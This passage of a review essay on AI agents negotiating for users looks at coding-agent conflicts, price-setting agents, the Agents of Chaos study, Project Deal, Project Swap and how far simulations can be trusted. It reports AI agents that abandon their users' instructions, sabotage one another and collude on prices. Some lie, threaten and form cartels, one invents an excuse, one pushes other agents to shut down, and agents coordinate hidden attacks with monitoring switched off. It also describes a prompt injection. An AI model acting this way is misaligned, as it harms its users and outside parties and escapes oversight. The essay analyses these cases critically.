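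### A truce that two users lose

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the performance of the three versions and keep the best. The Rust agent proposed an objective test while noting privately that Rust would probably win it. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and, in a private note, reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and abandoned their users' instructions.

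Suppose that each user gets 1 if the program ends up in their language and 0 otherwise, and that an endless fight gives everybody 0. Drawing lots would give each of the three users an expected payoff of one third. Now suppose that the Rust agent chooses a performance test as the criterion, and that Rust has a 90% chance of winning it while the others have 5% each. All three users still expect more from the test than from fighting, so each agent has a reason to accept it. The utilitarian rule ranks the test and the draw equally, because the payoffs total 1 either way. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all select the equal draw.

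Performance may also be the wrong thing to measure. A user might want Go because the staff who will maintain the program already know it, and a user who learned about the other two requests might happily withdraw their own. The agents could find this out only by asking the users. Because a contest and a request for human help both count as truces, the 98% figure doesn't show how often the agents consulted them.

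*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* concludes that agents shouldn't be able to decide among themselves whether a user's task is complete. It recommends limits that the agents cannot change, including narrower permissions, a rule that stops work when instructions conflict, and final approval by someone outside the negotiation. It adds that a central coordinator with real authority could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before work began. That would avoid the sabotage, but someone would still have to decide which two users would not get the language they wanted.

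### Sellers who agree on a price

In a second experiment from the same study, the people who stood to lose had no agent representing them, unlike the losers in the contest. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. They all paid the same wholesale price of 10.

Economists call this a Bertrand game. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, any seller charging well above 10 can lose all its sales to a rival that charges slightly less. In a single round, competition should push the price down to about 10, which is good for customers and leaves the sellers with almost no profit.

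When the agents could exchange private messages, they began to collude. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

Repetition makes this possible. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 90 sales equally. Each earns 30 × 5 = 150 per round. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny earns almost 450 once, but then earns nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10 for good. Let δ be the value a seller places on a unit of profit in the next round relative to one now. With n sellers, keeping to the high price pays if

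δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For three sellers, δ must be at least 2/3, and for eight it must be at least 7/8. Sellers in larger groups must be more patient because each one's share of the profit is smaller, while the gain from undercutting stays the same. They can collude this way without exchanging messages, as long as they can see each other's prices.

If customers still buy 90 units at the higher price, they pay 450 more per round, and the sellers gain the same amount. If some customers stop buying, they lose a worthwhile purchase. Someone who looked only at the sellers would see a group that avoided conflict, divided the gains equally and served its principals well. A welfare function that covers only the parties to an agreement doesn't include the harm to customers, and the rate at which agents agree doesn't measure it either.

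Matching prices in the silent version are a sign of collusion only if they stay well above cost. Sellers in perfect competition would also all charge the same price, about 10. Anthropic describes the matching but doesn't say how high the prices were.

Other experiments make the interpretation more plausible but also show that collusion can break down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, while agents that considered only the present priced competitively. Three patient agents reached 36%, though they took longer to coordinate. The figure fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program prevented lasting coordination, apparently because the program couldn't interpret the language model's cooperative prices. Collusion was probably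 easy in Anthropic's game because the sellers were all Claude models, and copies of one model tend to behave alike.

The agents' instructions also affect the prices they set. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments with two prompts, neither of which told the agents to collude. One stressed long-term profit, and the other mentioned that lower prices can increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher ones, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. The agents given the first prompt already understood that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt seems to have changed what they focused on.

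*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports learning algorithms that settled at competitive prices instead of colluding in a market with two sellers. It also proves that another common safeguard, using sellers that learn to do at least as well as any fixed price would have done, is not enough. Some of these sellers can still drive each other's prices arbitrarily high.

### The difficulty of preventing both conflict and collusion

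An agent that yields easily will end a fight over a program sooner, but it may also be more willing to join a cartel. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses this tension in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Developers want agents that keep to their own task when a group pushes for something else, but without taking extreme measures to complete it.

Anderson's main example of training that went wrong comes from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses. Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Because both were removed together, this doesn't show which was responsible, but it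 suggests that training agents to resist exploitation can also make them more likely to exploit others.

The opposite problem appeared when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work independently but coordinated through a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subordinates of other agents was an important cause of this deference to peers. The group's influence is hard to measure, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these evaluations. Still, like the customers in the pricing game, Hugging Face was harmed by an arrangement it had no part in.

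### Agents observed outside a fixed experiment

In the coding and pricing experiments, researchers set every agent's goal in advance. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead observed six agents that ran continuously for two weeks, with their own email accounts, files and access to the chat platform Discord. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

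The study's agents had four owners between them, but the clearest negotiation was between Doug and Mira, who had the same owner according to the project's website, Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* (2026). That negotiation therefore doesn't test how different people's agents negotiate with each other.

A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira explained why it had trusted the request, asked their owner for guidance, then accepted Doug's view and said it would refuse such requests in future. The agents seem to have formed a small norm through argument, without being told to. However, Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed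 it the next time. The disagreement was also about a risk to one owner rather than a conflict between two owners' wishes.

On another occasion, Doug and Mira both rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they had checked by asking one of the accounts the email said were stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation. Two agents that make the same mistake can become more confident without better evidence.

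The most hostile behaviour between agents began when a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a written constitution that the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added instructions to make other agents shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but it always gave in after the researcher reworded the instructions. It sent manipulative emails to Flux, an agent with the same owner. Without being told to, it also shared the constitution with Jarvis, an agent with a different owner. A norm that looks like an agreement among agents can therefore come from one outsider and can spread to agents whose owners never saw it.

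Ash and Flux could also cooperate too much. After a researcher told each to reply to the other's messages, they talked for about an hour, designed a procedure for coordinating with each other, and then ended the exchange themselves. Their owner had not asked for the procedure but paid for the computing time.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a single counterexample is enough to reveal a vulnerability, whereas showing that a system is robust takes extensive testing. They didn't estimate how often agents fail, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their cases. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, so an agent's resistance in one case is weak evidence that it is safe.

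Cases like these are also poor evidence about causes. Mira may have changed its position because Doug's argument was good, or because models of this kind tend to agree with whoever objects. To tell which, researchers would have to repeat the conversation many times with good and bad arguments. The conditions were also unusual, because people prompted most of the agents' actions and the setup ignored the software's security advice against letting strangers talk to an agent. None of the 16 published cases involved two owners who wanted opposite things and left their agents to settle it.

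## Whether an agent represents its user: experiments with real people

To find out whether an agent represents its user, researchers need a real user to compare it with. Most experiments on bargaining and shared resources use invented users, whose wishes are exactly what the researchers wrote down. Real people leave things out, may change their minds when they hear an offer, and may care about something nobody asked them about.

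### The same decision as with the person present

Jarrett and colleagues judge a stand-in by the group decisions it leads to. They compare three possible tests:

- The strictest asks for a clone. In every situation, the stand-in has to be exactly as likely as the person to make any given statement.
- A looser test looks at one step of the discussion at a time. Replacing the person must not change the expected value of what happens next.
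- The loosest test looks only at the end. The final outcomes must have the same expected value as if the person had taken part.

They choose the loosest test because the others can reject a stand-in for harmless differences. If the step-by-step test has to hold for every conceivable way of valuing a statement, only a clone can pass, since some of those ways will depend on a single word. Their measure is

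R(π*, π̃) = max L( E[Q(ω)] under π*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ ).

π* is how the real group behaves, and π̃ is how the group behaves with one or more stand-ins. Q gives the value of the outcome ω to each participant, and L is the distance between the two lists of expected values. The maximum covers a range of mechanisms and of ways to value outcomes. Jarrett and colleagues call the measure "representativity", although 0 is the perfect score and larger numbers are worse.

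Taking the maximum matters because a mistake can change the outcome under one mechanism but not under another. Suppose Leila and four neighbours vote on closing their street to cars, which would be worth 10 to her. Three of the others are in favour, but her stand-in misunderstands her and votes against, so the vote is three to two instead of four to one. If a simple majority is enough, the street still closes and the difference in value to Leila is 0. If the rule requires four votes, the street stays open and the difference is 10.

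The test also implies that a stand-in for a poor negotiator should negotiate poorly. This makes sense for a simulation meant to predict what the group would decide, but few people would want such an agent to sell their car. Jarrett and colleagues built their stand-ins for simulation and don't recommend them as substitutes for people who are accountable for decisions.

### Stand-ins in a political discussion

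They tested the idea on political questions, such as whether Britain should tax wealth above £10 million. Of the experiments with real people described below, this one comes closest to a conflict of values, because people disagree about what is fair as well as about what the tax would do. Three to five people took part in each discussion, which had four steps:

1. Each person writes an opinion on the question.
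2. A mediator drafts a group statement from the opinions. The mediator is a language model trained to write statements that the group will approve.
3. Each person writes a critique of the draft.
4. The mediator revises the statement in response to the critiques.

The participants never see each other's opinions or critiques. The stand-ins replaced people only at the third step.

The data came from an earlier study with 2,290 people and 1,662 discussions. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to predict the critiques that people had written. They tested the models on 462 other people and on new questions.

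Each stand-in received the draft, the person's opinion on the current question, and that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. In tests with the small model, replacing the material from other questions with demographic facts gave much worse results, and adding demographic facts to the person's own words made almost no difference.

One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger fine-tuned model also supported the tax and gave the same warning. Without fine-tuning, the larger model questioned whether the tax should exist at all. The small fine-tuned model wrote only that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well", which almost anyone who agreed with the draft could have written.

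Jarrett and colleagues used another model to estimate how strongly each replaced person would agree with the final statements. Stand-ins without fine-tuning lowered the estimated agreement significantly. Fine-tuned stand-ins lowered it little or not at all, whether they replaced one person or the whole group.

An LLM judge also compared the final statements with those based on the real critiques. When stand-ins replaced the whole group, the weakest model scored 30% below the best possible score, and the larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the others. When a stand-in replaced only one person, the models all did about equally well, and the weakest scored 13% below the best possible score. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to ignore critiques that differ from the rest.

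The mediator can hide a stand-in's mistakes, as the majority vote hid those of Leila's stand-in. This mediator ignores the kind of critique that a lone participant writes when objecting on principle, so a stand-in that left out the objection might score as well as one that insisted on it. Replacing every participant is therefore a better test of the stand-ins, though it still involves only one mediator.

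Several other features made the task easier. Each person had already written an opinion before the stand-in took over, so the mediator knew much of what that person thought. The participants also could not trade concessions or refuse a deal. The results support using stand-ins to express opinions, but offer little evidence of how well they would bargain. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that their long interviews improved predictions of people's opinions but not of their choices in economic games.

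Nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the statements written with the stand-ins' help. Jarrett and colleagues agree that human approval is the most solid basis for judging a representative, and propose testing it in future work.

### A market for colleagues' belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025, for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agents should behave. The researchers used the answers to write instructions for each person's agent and gave everyone a budget of $100.

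The agents met in a Slack channel, where the software chose at random which agent went next. An agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal, but it could not consult its owner at any point.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus versions were real, and the participants did not learn which one until they had completed a survey. In the real version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

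The next table shows the effect of having an Opus agent instead of a Haiku agent. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
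| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

These differences are large for such a small market. In the real version, each person took part in about five deals on average, so two more is a big increase. The average price across all versions was about $20, so an Opus agent gained its owner roughly an eighth of the price on each sale or purchase. In one case, the same buyer bought the same seller's broken bicycle for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

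The figures for deals per person are the most reliable, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared each participant with themselves. The price figures cover only items that sold, and the agents chose which deals to pursue. Anthropic notes that the price figures may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

The experiment had no version in which the employees traded for themselves, so it shows that one agent served its owner better than another, but not whether either agent got the result its owner would have got. The participants were mostly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, but they were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents.

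Some deals show how little the agents knew about their users. One agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already had. It had correctly guessed his taste, but a second snowboard is worth much less to him than the first. Another agent, arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, explained a late reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new home. The visit went ahead, but an invented excuse like this could embarrass a user in a more serious negotiation.

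### Did people notice the weaker model?

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals without realising it. After the trading, participants saw what they had bought and sold in all four versions and ranked the four outcomes. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the result from Opus and 11 the result from Haiku. Fairness ratings were almost identical for the two models (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides).

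This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because a sample of 28 can detect only a strong preference. If 61% of all such users preferred the Opus results, as 17 of these 28 did, a sample this size would give a statistically significant result only about one time in six. The average fairness rating could also be close to 4 if some deals were unfair to the buyer and others equally unfair to the seller.

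Some people may have noticed the prices and not cared. Someone could reasonably prefer paying $15 for a lamp they love to paying $12 for one they merely like. If the price difference doesn't matter to them, it hardly counts as poor representation under Jarrett and colleagues' definition, which is based on the outcome's value to the participant. But prices may matter more to people who trade with their own money for months than to employees with a gift card and a few items to sell.

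Users of commercial agents would also find it harder to notice a disadvantage. The participants in Project Deal could compare four sets of results, but a customer normally sees only the deal their own agent made.

### Ten books and a five-minute chat

In September 2026, Anthropic published Project Swap, a more controlled experiment in which employees at six offices each gave away a book. Each participant talked to Claude about their reading tastes for about five minutes and then sent an agent to trade with the others. To measure how well the agents understood their users, the researchers had both rank the same ten books. The agents put 61% of pairs in the same order as their users did.

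Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right on average, while guessing would get 22 or 23. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the pairs, the book the agent ranked first would average position 4.5 on the user's own list, compared with 5.5 for a book picked at random. Anthropic calls the 61% accuracy surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It's still a modest improvement on chance, and an agent this accurate would often give up the better of two books.

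An agent probably can't get a perfect score, because people don't always give the same answers twice, as Park and colleagues found when they repeated their survey. Rankings of unfamiliar books may be even less stable, particularly in the middle of the list, where the reader has only weak preferences.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users. In the notation of the first section, the agents' estimates of the type θ were more of a problem than their behaviour π. Better negotiation cannot fully make up for such errors, because an agent that misunderstands its user will bargain well for the wrong book. A longer conversation with the user, or a chance to ask about a particular offer, might help more.

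The agents would probably know their users less well in a conflict of values. Most people can say which authors they like, but they would find it harder to say in five minutes how much they would give up to keep a promise to a dead parent, and they may not know until they face the choice. Project Swap measured tastes in books, and Project Deal measured prices and tastes in household goods, so neither shows how well an agent would represent a moral conviction.

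### How much the user's instructions matter

In Project Swap, Anthropic repeated the book trades dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

In Project Deal, the users supplied the instructions themselves. One participant wanted to seem nice, not like a haggler, because the other traders were coworkers. Another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

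Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was only about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents did follow instructions about style. For example, one bargained throughout as a heartbroken cowboy because its user had asked it to.

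Imas, Lee and Misra, by contrast, found in *Agentic Interactions* (2025) that an agent's results depended on the demographic characteristics of the person who wrote its instructions and on how that person prompted it. Anthropic acknowledges that its own finding is somewhat in tension with theirs.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The only requests Project Deal tested were for aggression, which is a small part of what a person can tell an agent. Anthropic had good reason to adjust for asking prices, because people who ask for more may simply own better things. But an asking price is also an instruction, so the adjusted figure doesn't measure the whole effect of what users said.

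Claude's interviews may also have reduced the differences between users. Claude asked everyone about items, prices and style, so a participant who would have forgotten to mention a minimum price was asked for one. The researchers then wrote the instructions. When people write the instructions themselves, some will write much better ones than others.

Aggressive instructions may have affected sales even though the experiment didn't detect an effect. Their estimated effect on the chance of selling an item was 5.2 percentage points, not far below the 6.6 points for using Opus instead of Haiku, and neither estimate was statistically significant. Models were assigned at random, but users chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed from the others in many ways.

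Whether the model or the instructions matter more depends on which models and instructions the researchers compare. Opus and Haiku differ greatly in ability. If all users had the same model, their instructions would explain a larger share of the remaining differences. An experiment could settle much of this by having the same people both write their own instructions and be interviewed, then running the agents built from each on the same model.

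### Loyalty and consideration for others

An agent can understand its user well and still put someone else's interests first. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*, says that agents in the book experiment who were told to be tough and show no mercy did slightly better for their users. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted lower-ranked books so that every agent could get one.

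For example, suppose two agents are dividing the last two books, a novel and a cookbook, for their users, Hana and Tom. Hana values the novel at 8 and the cookbook at 5. Tom values the novel at 7 and has no use for the cookbook.

| Agreement | Hana | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana gets the novel, Tom the cookbook | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Hana gets the cookbook, Tom the novel | 5 | 7 | 12 |

If going home without a book is worth 0 to both, the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules all favour giving Tom the novel. But Hana loses 3 points, and her agent would be making that sacrifice on her behalf. She might gladly accept that loss for a colleague, but she would probably object if her agent accepted a lower price for her house because the buyer seemed to need the money.

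Hana's ranking of books can't show whether the agent was right to concede, because it records her taste in books and not how she wants to treat Tom. A score based on the ranking would count the concession as poor representation even if Hana approved of it. The prices in Project Deal have the same problem. An agent that accepts a slightly lower price because its owner wants to be nice to coworkers is following its owner's values, but it looks like a weak negotiator.

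This is the main way values enter the two markets, but the outcome measures don't capture it. Researchers could test whether considerate agents represent their users faithfully by showing users each concession and asking whether they would have made it. They would also need to ask users of tough agents whether they would have made the concessions their agents refused.

凤凰网, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers look after a client while keeping the result fair. They also say the company is working on rules for how its models should negotiate with each other, and has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment. A signed document could help settle whether an agent had permission to make a concession, but it would not help with wishes the user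 never thought to include.

Anthropic is reportedly also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. The agents in Project Deal were delegates, which act without asking. Advisers and coaches leave the decision to the user. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studies all three roles in an experiment with 243 participants. If the agent that bought the second snowboard had asked its user one question, it would not have bought it. But an agent that asks about every offer saves its user little work, and in a fast market the offer may be gone before the user replies.

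Other agents may also try to trick an agent into harming its user. In a negotiation that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between agents, one agent tried to make its opponent reveal private information through a prompt injection. A prompt injection hides commands in a message so that the recipient treats them as instructions.

Suspicion is an obvious defence, but it can also do harm. Anthropic reportedly wants its agents to be sceptical but not paranoid. In its experiment with three programming agents, misplaced suspicion led to sabotage. An agent that mistakes an honest objection for a trick could also lose its user a deal that both sides wanted.

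## How far the simulations can be trusted

A researcher may simulate a negotiation to learn how people with certain values would behave, or to learn how their AI agents would. The simulated agents should act as the people would in the first case, but in the second they only need to resemble the agents that people will really use. If 50 copies of a model all take the same road, they are poor stand-ins for commuters, but they may predict traffic quite well in a city where one company supplies everybody's navigation agent.

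### Looking for the best move instead of acting like a person

People in a negotiation hesitate, misjudge their position, concede late and sometimes settle for a mediocre deal. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, calls a model that reproduces this range of behaviour a sampler and one that looks for the best move a solver. Developers mostly train models to be good solvers, so a researcher who picks the strongest model may not get the most lifelike one.

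In Andric's simulations, a public authority and four parties with conflicting aims negotiated a regulation. Two scenarios concerned limits on trading by banks, and a third concerned whose electricity should be cut first in a shortage. One agent acted per turn, for at most 15 turns. It saw its own ranked objectives, the demands it must not give up and the last five public moves. It then supported, opposed, conceded, made a counterproposal or left, and gave a short reason. The authority would decide anything still open at the end.

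A fixed rule classified an ending as an agreement if at least two parties kept conceding through the final turns or if nearly everyone expressed support. Andric tested four models, three of which have an optional reasoning mode.

| Condition | Runs | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| No private notes, reasoning off | 180 | 1 |
| No private notes, reasoning on | 135 | 0 |
| Private notes about concessions and open issues | 180 | 141 |

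Reasoning changed how agents negotiated in some of the talks but not the outcomes. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning softened their positions in 93% of runs and never followed the same sequence of moves twice, yet all 15 runs ended without agreement. GPT-5.2 agents with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn of every run. A researcher who checked only for variety would have rejected the GPT-5.2 simulations and accepted the DeepSeek ones.

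If all n runs end the same way, a standard 95% lower limit for the true rate, the Wilson bound, is

n / (n + 3.84),

which is 0.80 for 15 runs. Human negotiators seldom fail that often. Andric cites evidence that people reject about 16% of offers in ultimatum games, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or refuse, and that about a third of official American negotiations over regulations reach full consensus. These settings differ from the simulated ones, and an authority that steps in at no cost makes holding out more attractive. For that reason, Andric's test disqualifies a model only if nearly all its runs end the same way.

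To check that agreement was possible, Andric had simple programs play one of the trading scenarios. Programs that conceded gradually as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 runs. Programs that never conceded, or conceded only after another program had, never agreed. The DeepSeek agents resembled the last kind, since they often softened their positions but did not reach a deal.

The private notes helped only when the agents wrote them themselves and used them to track the negotiation. The agents reached no agreements when they instead had more room to write, kept notes on other matters, reflected privately in free form, or received a ready-made summary of everyone's concessions. Even with the notes that helped, the simulation was unrealistic, because Gemini agents compromised in 42 of 45 runs, which is about as implausible as never agreeing.

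A few lines of instructions can therefore matter more than the parties' aims. This makes agreement rates hard to interpret. The 91% for untrained models in *Learning to Negotiate*, for example, might have been very different if the agents' notes had used another format. Andric recommends checking how often each ending occurs for each combination of model and instructions before using that combination. This check can rule out a model, but it cannot show that a model behaves like people, because no human groups played these scenarios.

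### Recognising the game

Models have been trained on descriptions of most famous social science experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. The researchers gave six recent models the instructions for each simulation and asked them to infer its purpose. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. They recognised about 95% of studies on dividing a sum of money and 91% of those on public goods or shared resources, but only 54% of negotiation studies. Older models had recognised 50.8% in a smaller sample, so the problem may be growing.

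A model that can name an experiment when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. The researchers got better evidence by repeating experiments with changes. One original study tested whether groups of three settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. Agents produced a stable pattern in 60.7% of cases when they could read a list of who liked whom, but in only 34.4% when they had to infer this from conversation. Another original study, on false news, told agents to show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits what one already believes. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

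*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises the same objection to the naming game, in which 24 agents settled on a shared letter. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a small committed group could overturn an established letter, whereas agents that simply knew the winning strategy would have kept to it. This is a good argument against one version of the objection, but each agent saw only its own last five rounds, so an agent that knew the game might also switch after several mismatches.

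An unfamiliar game would not solve the whole problem if researchers still told the agents what to want. Anagnou and Salge argue that a norm needs a stake, something an agent acts as if it cares about and that others can affect. In the donor game and the naming game, the researchers supplied the stake by telling agents to collect as many units or points as possible. The payoffs then largely determined what the agents did. Such experiments show that language models can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form without a score. Laboratory games with people have the same limitation, but researchers already know a lot about what people value outside the laboratory.

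A stake can also come from training, as with the purchasing agent that had no score to follow. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated stake. They discuss an experiment in which a model often repeated a wrong answer after reading that several invented participants had all given it, although the model had answered correctly on its own. The participants existed only as text and could not reward or punish the model. It was reproducing a habit that human communities enforce, so by Anagnou and Salge's definition, its conformity is not a norm of any group it belongs to.

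Competition can also make behaviour uniform without a norm. High-speed trading firms all want the fastest connection, because a firm with a slower one loses business to its rivals. Between Chicago and New York, this race cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13 and then to 8.5. No other outcome was stable, so the race is not a norm by Anagnou and Salge's tests.

Anagnou and Salge propose giving agents a situation without a score, then a matched version with explicit payoffs, and comparing the two. The difference should show which behaviour comes from the model itself. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning could show which stage of training is responsible. Researchers would then put the agents in a real group and remove their ability to reward or penalise each other, to see whether the behaviour disappears. They could run a similar test on replayed logs from systems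 in use. Throughout, they would have to measure actions, since an agent may apologise after a penalty and carry on as before.

This is still a proposal, and without a score, a researcher cannot calculate whether an agreement was Pareto-optimal. That calculation still requires the version with payoffs, even if researchers learn less about norms from it.

### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have seen so far, so they can make the same choices. Anthropic reports that 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their version of the code. In several runs of a fiction workshop without a set subject, more than one agent called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all defected at the same moment. In another experiment, agents sharing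 a limited job queue flooded it with automatic requests, and one run had 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs.

This similarity is harmful when a group needs its members to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* gives an exact measure of the loss. Nine agents each had one job left and chose between server A, which could finish six jobs, and server B, which could finish two. If m agents choose A and the rest choose B, the number of finished jobs is

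min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2).

The nine agents can finish at most eight jobs, which happens when six or seven of them choose A. But they all read the same text and could not see each other's choices, so each chose A with the same probability. The best probability is about 0.74, at which they finish 7.40 jobs on average. If all nine choose A, they finish only six.

After learning that A was working again, nearly all the agents from four of the five models chose it. Any one of them would have done better at B, where it was sure to get a place, than at A, where nine agents competed for six places. Agents from the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose B and finished only 4.88 jobs.

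Unexplained private numbers had already helped GPT-6.1 Sol agents spread their requests, so the researchers tested whether the numbers had to differ within a group. In one condition all nine agents had the same number, and in another they had different numbers. The table shows the average number of finished jobs.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
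| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Across all groups, the last two conditions used the same numbers, and the overall share of agents choosing A hardly changed. The improvement therefore came from differences within each group. Haiku agents chose A whatever number they had, so randomly varying the instructions is not a reliable remedy.

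Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) also compared agents with people in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. If n of N drivers use a road, the trip on that road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes.

When the agents received a daily tip naming the previously less crowded road, their trips averaged 64 minutes. Adding a warning that many drivers were expected to follow the tip raised the average to 95. Nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching to the emptier road. None of the ten simulated populations escaped this pattern in 100 rounds.

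Six groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, which probably kept traffic balanced between the roads. In other groups that mixed people with agents, the people increasingly used the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If each agent had been driving for a user, those users would have done worse than the people who drove themselves, even though everyone wanted the same thing.

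The effect depends on the model and its settings. The warning delayed Claude Haiku 4.5 agents by only about three minutes and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents by only about five. Reasoning reduced the problem for GPT-5.4 mini, but GPT-6 Luna agents at their default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. Every agent also had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess each other.

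Similarity may help agents that need to make the same choice. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. If several wanted the same goal, each of them separately named the robot that should take it. Suppose the goal is three steps from robot 1 and four from robot 2, while robot 1's alternative is five steps away and robot 2's is eight. The team finishes in eight steps if robot 1 takes the goal and in five if robot 2 does, so both should name robot 2.

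Over 8,511 conflicts, five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time, and the best reached 99.0%. The other two, both Llama models, reached 71% and 61%. Using the same model in both robots may not explain the high rates, however. The robots shared one objective and had the same information about costs, so two different models that both calculated correctly would also have agreed. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test pairs of different models, and no robot had a user who would lose out if it gave way.

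Using a different model for each side would show whether two opposed personas agree only because they share a model, but it would also introduce differences in bargaining skill. A researcher can separate the two effects by running each pair of models twice and swapping their assigned values for the second run.

### Personas that change words but not actions

Zhang and colleagues checked the personas for their village with a values questionnaire, but the answers may reveal little about what an agent will do. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' descriptions of their own personality were coherent but did not predict their choices.

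In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) examined when models' answers about themselves predict their behaviour. They tested 11 models on taking risks in a card game, yielding to other people's opinions, reporting confidence honestly and relying on stereotypes. Before each task, they asked the model either about broad personality traits or about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether it intended to turn over cards carefully.

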